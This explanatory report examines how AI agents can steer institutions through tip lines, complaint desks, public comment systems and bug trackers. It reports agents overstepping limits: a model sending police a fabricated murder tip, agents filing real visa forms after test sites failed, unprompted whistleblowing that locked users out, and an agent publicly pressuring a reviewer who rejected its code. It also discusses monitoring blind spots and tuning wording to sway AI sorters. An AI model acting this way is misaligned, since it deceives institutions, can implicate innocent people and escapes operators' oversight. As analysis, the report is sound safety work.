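# Monitoring AI influence exerted through other institutions' routing and triage systems

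## What are routing and triage systems, and how can an AI agent act through them?

Triage means deciding which incoming items matter most, which can wait and which to drop. Routing means deciding which person, team or queue handles each one. Any organisation that receives more items than its staff can examine does both. Police forces do this with tips, regulators with complaints, online platforms with flagged posts, and software projects with bug reports.

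AI agents have begun to use these channels. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email or filing forms, to carry out a task. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, define agents more fully as goal-directed software that plans, acts and corrects itself over many steps, using tools. The person or organisation running the agent is its operator, and the body whose channel it uses is the receiving institution. An agent can get something done by sending that institution a report that its staff then act on. The staff make the decision, and the rules may allow every step. In that case, a monitor that looks for break-ins or forbidden actions would find neither.

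### From intake to action

A passer-by might use a city's online form to report that a warehouse has a blocked fire exit. At intake, the system stores the text, gives it a number and records the time, the address and the category the sender picked from a menu. At triage, a clerk or a program judges how urgent the report is. Routing sends it to a team, perhaps fire safety or building control, which have different staff and backlogs. Somebody on that team decides whether to send an inspector. The action is the inspector's visit and any fine or closing order that follows. The sender takes part only in the intake, but their words and choice of category stay with the report through every later stage.

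In emergency dispatch, a call-taker asks scripted questions, software turns the answers into a priority code, a dispatcher picks an ambulance or patrol car, and the crew sets off. The whole sequence can take a minute or two. Until the crew arrives, the caller's words are often the only evidence.

Content moderation starts when a user flags a post and picks a reason, such as harassment. A classifier, a program trained to sort items into categories, scores the post. The score sets the post's place in the review queue or, in clear cases, triggers removal without human review. Otherwise, a moderator who knows the language and the relevant rule decides whether to remove the post, limit its spread or leave it up. In support ticketing, a customer might write that a payment failed. The ticketing software tags the message as a billing matter, sets a priority and places it in a team's queue, and an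 employee decides whether to refund the money.

In all three settings, software now does much of the sorting, while people still make more of the decisions. Public bodies have been slower to adopt it. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which officials or other reputable sources blamed the public's use of AI for a surge in requests to a government service. In 21 of them, the government responded with its own AI tools, nearly always to handle a single step. The paper also reports that some countries already use AI for intake screening, triage and standard letters, and even to handle whole routine cases. When software does the sorting, it may set an item's place in the queue before any human reads it.

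### Legitimate input

A legitimate input is an item that someone sends through an open channel, in a form the channel accepts, without breaking in or hiding commands for the software. The term describes only how the item is sent, so a legitimate input can still contain false information.

Suppose an agent has gone through the public safety records of every warehouse in a district. If it reports every blocked exit it found, its input is true and representative, and the city gets roughly the picture its own staff would have got by looking. If it reports only the blocked exits at one company because its operator competes with that company, each report is still true, but the selection serves the operator's interests. If it reports a blocked exit where the way out is clear, the input is false, though its form is valid. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports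 that a model made by the AI company Anthropic sent this kind of input, a false tip about an unsolved murder, through a Philadelphia police website.

An inspector can expose a false report by visiting the site, but a visit can't reveal that an agent chose which true reports to send. If the agent reports a blocked exit, the inspector will find it blocked. Selected input differs from representative input in what the agent left out, and the city never receives that part.

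Hacking is different because the hacker gets past a barrier, and might then reorder the city's queue directly or read its files. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) makes this distinction in its list of incidents, which has one category for exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and another for submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. Hidden instructions, usually called prompt injection, are also different because they are aimed at the triage program rather than the staff. An example is a concealed line telling a language model to mark the item urgent.

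The line between legitimate input and prompt injection is a little blurred. A sender may learn that a certain phrase moves complaints up the queue and use it wherever it is accurate. Although the sender chose the phrase for its effect on a machine, it is still legitimate input by the definition above, because a human reader sees the same sentence and it contains no command.

### A worked example: 100 reports and 40 inspections

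A city receives 100 reports a week about unsafe premises and has enough inspectors for 40 visits. It picks the 40 at random, so every report has a 40% chance. Then an agent adds 25 true reports about one company's premises. With 125 reports and still only 40 visits, each report's chance falls to 40/125, or 32%. On average, the company gets 25 × 0.32 = 8 visits, and the other 100 reports get 32, down from 40.

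That loss is displacement, which occurs when an added item takes some of a fixed capacity and leaves less for other people's items. With *K* inspections, *N* ordinary reports and *m* added ones, the company can expect to get *mK*/(*N* + *m*) of the inspections, and everyone else loses that number because *K* is fixed.

Eight is an average, and in most weeks the draw would give the company between six and ten. A sender who wants only one visit from an inspector needs far fewer reports. Seven added reports give a better than 95% chance of at least one visit, compared with about 40% for a single report.

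The calculation assumes that the city counts the 25 reports separately and that none of the original 100 concerned the same company. Merging duplicates would shrink the effect, though not by much if the reports described 25 different sites. The city may not end up worse off. If the company runs the most dangerous buildings in town, eight visits there may uncover more than eight visits elsewhere. But whoever chose the 25 reports made that judgement instead of the city's staff.

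In a random draw, the sender can control only how many items to send and when. The same 25 reports would get about 12 inspections in a week with 60 other reports, but four or five in a week with 200 others.

Few institutions choose which reports to act on at random, and a city that ranks them by urgency gives the sender more ways to influence its choice. The sender can choose the channel or category. A blocked exit could be a matter for the fire service, the building department or a workplace-safety regulator, each with its own powers and queue. The sender can also choose the wording, since "exit obstructed" and "staff could be trapped in a fire" may describe the same pallet. It can select among true facts too, mentioning the pallet but omitting that the manager moved it an hour later. If the city then plans future visits based on what past visits found, the sender's influence in one week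 may also affect visits in later weeks, through what researchers call a feedback loop.

Counting items can understate displacement, because when staff hours are fixed, one very long item can push out many short ones. Schmitz and colleagues distinguish growth in the number of requests from growth in the complexity of each one. In one of their cases, some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

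### The threat argument

The case for treating this as a safety problem has four premises:

1. Institutions act on what outsiders send them.
2. They cannot check all of it.
3. Agents can supply it cheaply.
4. The people who monitor agents mostly watch what an agent does directly.

If all four hold, an agent can cause outcomes through an institution, and nobody watching the agent will attribute those outcomes to the agent.

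Intake channels exist so that institutions can act on outside reports, and some public bodies have a legal duty to process whatever arrives. It is nearly as certain that institutions have limited capacity to check these reports. Schmitz and colleagues note that many government services run close to capacity because of tight budgets, inefficiency or legal obligations to keep overheads low. Making requests slightly easier can add a lot of demand. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%. People have also exploited limited capacity without automation. Vexatious litigants, for example, overwhelm courts by filing large numbers of meritless claims, each of which they have a right to file. Filing takes enough effort that such litigants have so far been rare, so courts have been able to deal with them one at a time.

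There is good evidence that AI helps people produce text cheaply, but little evidence of more autonomous use. In 87% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, language models helped people write legally sophisticated prose at little cost. People handled the rest of the submission themselves, and agents navigating government websites on their own were "not yet evident". This may be because text generation matured sooner. It may also be because officials can recognise a long machine-written letter but can't tell whether an agent or a person filled in a short form. The dataset cannot settle this, since it contains only surges that somebody had already blamed on AI, some of which began before ChatGPT existed.

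The premise about monitoring has the least support. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search the company ran after its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The company searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had a Claude model review the 9.2 million flagged. This turned up the four incidents already known and no others as serious. The search reasonably focused on unauthorised access, so it provides little evidence of how developers monitor influence through permitted channels. Developers do notice some such actions, since Anthropic published cases of wrongly submitted forms a month later, though it rated them much less severe than the break-ins.

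A better argument for the premise is that controls apply to single actions, so they can miss a combined effect. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI's consumer agents, called Dots, ask for the user's approval before sensitive actions. If a user had to approve the 25 truthful reports in the city example one by one, each would look harmless, and the eight lost inspections would show up only in the city's totals. Tang and Saadé write more generally that accountability for agents is "no longer anchored to a single click, command, or moment of authorization".

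The harm can be severe, and not limited to skewed inspection lists, because of the power some receiving institutions hold. One way to make an agent safe is to restrict the tools, accounts and machines it can use. An agent with only an email account could not itself search a house, shut a factory, freeze a bank account or withdraw software that hospitals depend on, but it could write to the police, regulators, banks and software maintainers who can do these things, and most of them accept messages from strangers. Humans have already used this route dangerously in "swatting", where a caller invents an armed emergency so that police storm somebody's home. Displacement can be dangerous too, since an ambulance on its way to one address is not free for another.

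However, institutions with dangerous powers tend to limit them with checks such as warrants, hearings and appeals. Schmitz and colleagues also expect fees, rate limits and similar obstacles to contain most surges, and they do not think floods of requests pose a severe operational risk to governments. But that judgement is about volume, and an agent pursuing one outcome might need only the seven reports in the city example, which no rate limit designed for floods would catch. The argument is most worrying where the powers are large and the checks come after the action, as in emergency dispatch, and much weaker where a court must agree first.

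### Consumer agents in late 2026

Ordinary people now have agents that can use these channels. Meta launched one, Muse, in the United States on September 8, 2026. It can send email, open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). It can also book and buy things (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, 2026). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Fewer use it regularly, with just over 3 million people giving it at least one prompt a week some weeks after the launch, according to internal data described in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

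OpenAI's Dots each have their own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, writes that they send email, browse and make purchases through whatever accounts the user opens to them. OpenAI first offered them only to individuals on a $100-a-month plan and to customers on some of its business plans. On December 2, 2026, it extended them to its $20 plan and to Europe, crediting efficiency gains. One of its newer models does the harder everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost of the model that powered Dots at launch.

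None of these figures includes messages to public bodies or to any other organization's complaints desk. OpenAI measures its agents on domestic tasks, such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists, though filling in a city's report form takes much the same skills. If one in a thousand of Muse's 3 million weekly users had it file one report a week, it would file 3,000 reports a week. Spread across the country's institutions, these would hardly be noticeable, but if a shared grievance led users to send them all to the city in the example, they would amount to thirty times its normal intake.

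## What have AI agents submitted to outside institutions so far?

The best-documented case of an AI agent sending a report to a public authority is a false tip about a murder in Philadelphia. Anthropic found the tip while reviewing its own test records and published the case, along with several others, on October 9, 2026. The Philadelphia police issued a statement the same day. Worse conduct occurred in a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, where Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These disclosures don't show how often agents act this way, because nobody has published a count of all the forms and messages that agents send.

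### The Philadelphia murder tip

Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out on the live sites. One page described an unsolved killing and had a form for tips. It belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which the Philadelphia police launched to gather information about open cases, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

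Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or "submit anything destructive". But nothing in the model's instructions prohibited sending a form, according to the company's report, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Most of the forbidden actions have a direct effect, whereas a message to the police has an effect only if somebody reads it and acts. The instructions therefore ruled out a false tip only if the model regarded it as destructive.

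The model submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on July 18. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The street was real, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) cites a passage in which Anthropic acknowledged that the page gave no description of a perpetrator. The model also asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant, but it left the name and contact fields blank, which made the tip anonymous. The ban on entering personal data, which was meant to make the test safer, may explain the blanks.

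The invented tip added nothing to what was already on the department's own page except the suggestion that a witness existed. That might have been enough to send somebody back to the street to ask questions. A more detailed invention, with a car or a name in it, could have taken far more of the investigators' time or drawn suspicion onto an innocent person.

The website stored the tip and sent a notification email, which went to spam. The police say that nobody reviewed the tip and that it never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, where staff would have vetted it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the police credited their human-review safeguards with limiting the damage, but this tip stopped before any human review. ABC News notes that officials did not explain why the email went to spam. The filter may have reacted to the blank fields or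 to the wording, or it may catch many genuine tips too. Its success here is weak evidence that it would stop a false tip with a name and a working phone number.

Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The company had been reviewing old test transcripts since July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving scenarios it considered lower-risk for later. It shut down the automated test the same day. According to the police, Anthropic did not notify them until October 7. Anthropic says it told them "as soon as our technical review was complete". Novaknown reports that the two sides met on October 8 and that officers then found the tip in the website's records and the email still in the spam folder. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

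Only Anthropic's records identified the source of the tip. The police had the text, but no name to check and no reason to look for one. Once Anthropic came forward, they could match its account to an entry in their files. If Anthropic had deleted the transcript or never searched it, the tip would have remained an anonymous message in a spam folder. Al Jazeera describes the tip as the first known instance of an AI sending a false tip to authorities, and Novaknown repeats the description. That claim is hard to interpret because other police forces may hold earlier tips that no operator has claimed.

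### Example content or false testimony

According to Anthropic, Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task". Human software testers similarly type an invented customer into an order form to see whether it works. The vague tip and the blank fields fit this explanation, since somebody trying to mislead detectives would probably have described a suspect. But the model did not label the text as a test, and it sent the form when it could have left it as a draft.

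The police objected that an AI system had presented fabricated information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide". Rosenberg (2026), in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*, writes that the model "posed" as someone who knew about the case. Both descriptions could be accurate even if the model was not trying to deceive anyone, because the form contained a first-person claim to have seen someone, with no indication that the claim was a sample.

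The two accounts are compatible because Anthropic explains why the model wrote the tip, while the police describe what they received. The model's reasons make little difference to a police force deciding how to handle the next anonymous tip, since the message won't include them. They matter more to Anthropic, which has to work out what to change.

The company's broader diagnosis is less convincing here. It attributes most of the behaviours in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given, as Fortune reports. That describes the tip poorly, because no restriction kept the model from submitting the form or completing its task. It seems more likely that the model had been told to perform tasks on live websites and treated a police form like any other form. Training a model to stop at obstacles would not obviously have prevented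 this, but an instruction not to submit forms might have. Anthropic has since gone further and turned off live internet access in its internal tests.

### Visa applications and missing confirmation pages

Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The applications were for nonimmigrant visas, which cover temporary stays such as tourism and study. Anthropic did not name the agency in its report, but the New York Times did, according to Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026). The agents submitted one application in May and 19 in August, and the department had processed none of them when the error came to light, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

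Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, writes that the agents filed the visa forms after practice environments failed to load. If that is right, persistence explains this case much better than it explains the Philadelphia case, because an agent that could not open the practice form found the real one and continued the task.

The May application came about three months before the others. If anyone had recognised that it came from a test, the agents might never have submitted the other 19. But the State Department had little reason to look into one incomplete form, since people often abandon applications or fill them in badly. Anthropic was better placed to notice, because it knew which tests it was running and could have checked the agents' actions against the practice site they were supposed to use.

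The visa process also has barriers that a tip line lacks. An applicant ordinarily has to pay a fee and attend an interview, so an online form is not enough to get a visa. Twenty forms also add very little to the millions of applications the department receives each year. The police can act on a tip as soon as they read it, so one false tip could do more harm than all 20 applications.

In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill out forms and stop before the final step. Several times, the model submitted the form anyway, "expecting there to be an additional confirmation page". Many websites show a summary of the answers for the user to confirm before sending them, but others send everything at the first press of a button. The two kinds of page can look identical until the button is pressed, so an agent told to stop just before submission has to predict what the site will do next.

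Consumer agents face the same difficulty. The approval step in OpenAI's Dots works only if the agent recognises which click is sensitive. A wrong guess on a shopping site might place an unwanted order, which the user can usually cancel, but a complaint to a regulator is harder to withdraw, and the institution may have to keep a record of it anyway. Novaknown reports that Venkat Margapuri of Villanova University, who was not involved in the tests, calls unauthorised form submission "a high-risk action".

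Anthropic says that it notified each government agency involved in the cases it has identified so far, and that those cases had minimal real-world impact. The claim about impact is probably true, though the company could examine only the cases it had found. The White House has since told AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents.

### Tests of models that report wrongdoing

Nothing suggests that the agents in the Philadelphia and State Department cases were trying to get the institution to act. Researchers have also tested whether agents will contact authorities to prompt action. In these tests, an agent working for a fictional organisation finds evidence of misconduct and has some way to write to outsiders. Reporting the misconduct to them is usually called whistleblowing.

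The behaviour became widely known in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a 120-page report on the model's safety tests. In one scenario, the model worked inside the systems of a fictional pharmaceutical company, with access to email and instructions to act boldly in service of values such as integrity and public welfare. It found signs that managers were falsifying clinical trial data and wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration and the inspector general of the health department, setting out the evidence. Fortune (2025) describes the alarmed reaction to the system card and defends Anthropic for publishing such results.

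Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 frequently took bold action when its users were doing something egregiously wrong, it had access to a command line, and its instructions encouraged initiative. This included locking users out of systems and sending bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement. Earlier models had done similar things less readily. Anthropic did not condemn whistleblowing in principle but warned that the behaviour could misfire if an agent had only incomplete or misleading information.

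Other researchers reproduced the result in Claude and in other companies' models, according to a commentary O'Reilly published soon afterwards. Its author did not believe that anyone had observed the behaviour outside tests.

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao, Bergman and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes whistleblowing more or less common, defining it as disclosing suspected misconduct to someone outside the conversation without the user's instruction or knowledge. The researchers ran agents from several model families through a varied set of staged misconduct scenarios, then changed one feature of the setting at a time.

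Reporting rates differed widely between model families. They rose substantially when the instructions included a line urging the agent to act morally. They fell when the agent had a more complex task, and also when it had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow, which gave it obvious alternatives to reporting. The researchers also checked whether the models could tell that the scenarios were staged, and found less evidence of this than in comparable earlier work.

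These results suggest that the most dramatic tests overstate what agents would do in ordinary office work, where tasks are longer and instructions rarely mention conscience. They also suggest that operators bear a good deal of responsibility, because telling an agent to "act with integrity" makes it more likely to message a regulator, even if the company expects the phrase to have no effect.

AI agents' reports may not be accurate. In 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays the user and simulates the environment to test how another model behaves. In trials with Petri, models were more likely to report misconduct when they had more autonomy, when the organisation's leaders were less complicit, or when the harm was more serious. But some also tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as one fictional company dumping clean water into the ocean and another putting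 sugar in candy. The models seem to have responded partly to the story of an insider discovering a company's secret, and not only to the harm.

<br>

The leaders' complicity affected the models' decisions, but how much it raised or lowered reporting is less certain. The false alarms matter more to a receiving institution. Suppose agents work at 1,000 companies, one of which is falsifying safety data. If an agent reports real misconduct 90% of the time and innocent conduct 1% of the time, the regulator can expect about eleven false reports for every true one. Those rates are invented, but the problem arises whenever serious misconduct is rare.

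Anthropic has since told Claude to more or less rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. The instruction is in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how Claude should behave. The company says such whistleblowing could be justified in principle, but it doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough yet. The Philadelphia tip also came from a model with written instructions, so the policy does not guarantee that Claude will comply.

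These tests measure how willing models are to report, but they don't show what an institution would do with a report, because no real regulator received the messages.

### A rejected code contribution

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain the library and review proposed changes, closed the proposal because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for each contribution. The agent then published a blog post that named Shambaugh, accused him of prejudice and speculated about his motives. It also linked to the post in the project's discussion.

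The proposal was legitimate input, and the project handled it normally. The blog post is a boundary case because the agent had left the intake channel and was publicly pressuring Shambaugh, who ran it. The rejection stood, and the agent later apologised. Someone claiming to be its operator eventually came forward anonymously and denied having told it to write the post. Shambaugh could see such open pressure at once, but he could not tell who was responsible for the agent.

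### How the cases compare

| Case | Was the content true? | Was influence sought? | Did the institution act on it? | Who noticed, and when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia tip | No | Probably not | No, the notification went to spam | Anthropic, after 72 days |
| Visa applications | Incomplete | No sign of it | No, the department processed none | Anthropic disclosed the form submissions in October, about five months after the first application |
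| Whistleblowing tests | Usually true within the scenario, with some false alarms | Yes | No real institution received anything | The researchers, from the test records |
| matplotlib | A genuine code proposal, then a post guessing at a reviewer's motives | Yes | The project rejected the proposal and did not reverse its decision | The reviewer, almost immediately |

None of these cases combines true content, an agent seeking an outcome and a real institution that acted as the agent wanted. That may be because such cases are still rare, but they would also be the hardest to find. Anthropic could recognise an invented witness as a mistake when it read the transcript, and Shambaugh was very likely to notice an article about himself. An operator would find no such sign in its records of accurate but selective complaints, like those in the warehouse example.

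## Does machine-written input change what institutions decide?

Institutions have already decided on many complaints, letters and bug reports that people wrote with AI, so the evidence about these is better than the evidence about what AI agents submit themselves. In most of this research, a person chose the cause and sent the message, and AI only helped with the wording.

### Consumer complaints

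The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit agencies and passes each one to the company concerned. The company decides whether to offer relief, such as a refund or a corrected record. If the complainant agrees, the bureau publishes the complaint's text along with the company's response, so researchers can see what people wrote and what relief, if any, they got.

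Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated how much of the text in 687,241 complaints from January 2022 to September 2024 was written with AI help. They estimated the share from language patterns across large batches of complaints rather than classifying each one. Their estimate was about 1.5% before people began using ChatGPT, which they treat as the method's false-positive rate. It rose to 15.3% by August 2023, then more slowly to 17.7% by August 2024. The slowdown is the least certain part of the result because, as they acknowledge, newer models may write text that is harder to tell from human writing.

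Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, examined whether AI-written complaints succeed more often. They ran 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024 through a detection program, counting those that scored at least 99% as AI-written and those that scored 5% or less as human-written. Among complaints sent after ChatGPT's release, companies gave relief in 49.3% of the AI-written cases and 39.9% of the human-written ones.

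That gap could come from the people rather than the writing, since those who turn to AI might be more persistent or have stronger cases. To separate the two, the researchers used instrumental variables, a technique that requires something that makes AI use more likely but has no other effect on the company's answer. They chose two features of the complainant's zip code: the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. People in areas where either share was high used AI more.

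The calculation first predicts, from the zip code and other details, how likely each complaint is to be AI-written. It then estimates the effect of AI use on relief. This second step treats any gap between the prediction and a person's actual use of AI as a sign of personal traits missing from the data. It adjusts for that gap, the subject and content of the complaint, and local income and education. By this method, AI use raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9), or roughly one extra success for every 14 or 15 complaints.

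The estimate depends on the assumption that the two zip-code features affect relief only through AI use. The researchers checked this on 624,588 complaints from January 2017 to October 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and found that neither feature predicted relief. This supports the assumption but can't rule out a link that arose later, for instance if companies changed how they handled certain kinds of customers in 2023.

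Shin and colleagues tested the effect of the writing more directly in three experiments. They had ChatGPT edit real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they would be to offer compensation. Edited complaints scored about 0.3 points higher, both among 301 members of the public and among 303 people who had worked in finance. In the third experiment, with 406 participants, the edited and unedited versions were equally long, and the difference fell to 0.17. The results are weak evidence about real payouts, because participants weren't spending a company's money, but they support the idea that presentation alone can change a decision.

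### Letters to legislators

AI gave no such advantage in an experiment by political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner. In 2020 they sent more than 30,000 emails to over 7,000 US state legislators. Undergraduates wrote half of the emails and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. They argued for left-wing or right-wing positions on guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes.

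Legislators replied slightly less often to machine-written letters than to human-written ones. Kreps and Kriner's own account, Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, puts the overall difference at only 2 percentage points, with no difference on three of the six issues. Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* reports that human letters received more replies on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some readers noticed oddities, including one who wrote back to ask "Rebecca" why she had described herself as a single father.

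The result differs from that of the complaint study partly because the two studies made different comparisons. Kreps and Kriner compared a weak model's letters with advocacy letters they had asked students to write, while Shin and colleagues compared AI text with what ordinary customers had written. Kreps and Kriner also measured replies, which are much further from a decision. A reply shows that an office treated the sender as a constituent, but the experiment did not test whether either kind of letter changed a vote.

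### Public comments

US agencies often have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, wrote a program that composed and submitted 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Weiss reports in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* that he stopped once they made up more than half of all comments received, and then withdrew them. People he asked to sort a sample could not tell the program's comments from human ones.

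The website began blocking one of the internet addresses that the program used, but the program kept submitting comments from the others, according to Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?* (2020). Weiss told the Harvard Gazette, in *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020), that he wanted agencies to understand what their policies might lead to. Because he withdrew the comments, the test shows that an agency would accept them, but not whether they would have influenced it.

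A real campaign came much closer to a decision in 2025. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, was considering rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. More than 20,000 comments against the rules came from CiviClick, a company that sells an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology. In June, the district's board rejected the rules seven to five.

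Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments, and that the Los Angeles Times concluded the flood of emails "almost certainly" influenced the vote. Two members voting the other way would have reversed the result, so a small influence could have been enough. But nobody can observe how the board would have voted without the emails, and members could have had other reasons to oppose the rules, such as cost.

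The district's staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, and at least three denied having written, according to *Advocates call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to investigate AI* by California Environmental Voters, which campaigned for an investigation. The group adds that officials in North Carolina heard similar denials in disputes over gas infrastructure. In March 2026, California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

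Three denials in a small sample don't show how many of the 20,000 comments were sent without the named person's consent. The AI's role is also unclear, since Planning Magazine reports only that the platform "may have helped generate" the emails. A platform might help a real opponent of the rules phrase an email, or it might send one in the name of someone who has never heard of the rules. Both emails could make the same argument in the same words, but the second would have a false sender, which matters a great deal to a board that counts emails as a measure of public opinion.

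### When the sorter is also a language model

As institutions hand the first sort to software, a message may have to persuade a language model. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models prefer machine-written text. They took human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write their own versions. The same five models then chose between the human and machine versions of each item. The researchers asked which product to buy or which paper to include in a review, without saying who had written each version.

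All five models tested chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. These figures come from *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), which recalculated them from the original data.

The human comparison is the weakest part of the study. An earlier version, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), relied on a small group of research assistants. They disliked GPT-4's product descriptions but preferred its paper abstracts 60% of the time, so for abstracts the models may just have been choosing the better writing. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, adds that because the texts weren't labelled, the models may not have been reacting to AI authorship itself. This affects what the bias should be called, but a person whose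 plain report loses its place in a queue is no better off if the cause was style.

Some models were also strongly biased towards the text shown first, or the one shown second. One model chose the first text 92% of the time in one run. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so this bias mostly hides preferences between the texts themselves rather than creating them.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* found a similar pattern in job applications. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, had seven language models write their own versions, and then used the models as recruiters. Most tended to choose their own version over the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely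 to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. No real employer took part, and recruiters normally compare different people's résumés, not two versions of one person's.

Models do not appear to favour only their own prose, so an agent that writes in the ordinary style of a language model may do well with many different sorters, often without having to find out which model the institution uses. In data from Laurito and colleagues, Żatuchin found that models' extra preference for their own text was 1.9 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The data were probably sufficient to detect a preference of 3.4 points or more. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own résumés over those of some rivals, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference for their own.

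This could change an institution's priorities even if every statement it receives is true. In the city with 100 reports and 40 inspections, suppose a language model picks which reports to inspect. All the reports are true and equally urgent, but an agent wrote 20 of them. An unbiased model would give those 20 reports eight inspections on average. If the model is 60% more likely to pick a machine-written report, the highest figure in the hiring simulation, they get about eleven, and the other 80 reports get about 29 instead of 32. At the lowest figure, 23%, the agent's reports get a little over nine. Checking the facts or counting the reports wouldn't reveal the shift, because every report is true and the city receives no more of them than usual.

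The effect is probably smaller when the reports differ in substance. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, took 1,000 complaints from the same US financial database and told AI models to rewrite each one in 36 styles without changing any facts. The styles imitated people of different ages, places, education and social status. Three AI systems then decided whether each version deserved money, some other remedy or nothing. Older, better-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but the differences in how often they won money were all within half a percentage point. Changing the relevant facts had an effect 49 to 387 times as large.

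AI wrote all the versions in Priest's experiment, so the experiment doesn't compare human with machine writing. But it suggests why the earlier results look so dramatic. When a model has to choose between two descriptions of the same product, only the style differs, so even a faint preference can decide the choice every time. A system sorting reports of a blocked exit and a broken lamp has a much better basis for choosing, because the problems themselves differ.

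Style is then most likely to matter in close cases. In Priest's tests, two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, mostly for reasons that had little to do with whose style each was written in. An agent might exploit this by trying several accurate wordings on a model similar to the institution's sorter and sending the one that did best. Priest did not test that strategy, and it would work only if the two models behaved much alike.

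Institutions can weaken these preferences but may not remove them. Xu and colleagues cut models' preference for machine text over human text by 17% to 63% by telling them to ignore where a résumé came from or by having several models vote. Priest had a model rewrite every complaint in one plain style before the decision. In one system, this removed about 90% of the gaps linked to education and social status. In another, it reversed two of the gaps, and it did not make individual decisions more stable.

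### Vulnerability reports to curl

Curl is a free program for moving data across the internet, with billions of installations and a small team of maintainers. Anyone can report a suspected vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, and the maintainers then have to work out whether it exists, whether it endangers anyone and how severe it is. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, has publicly described how AI changed this work.

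At first, the problem was false reports. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) examine one that blamed a function that did not exist and included a made-up crash record. Such reports became so common that curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities on February 1, 2026.

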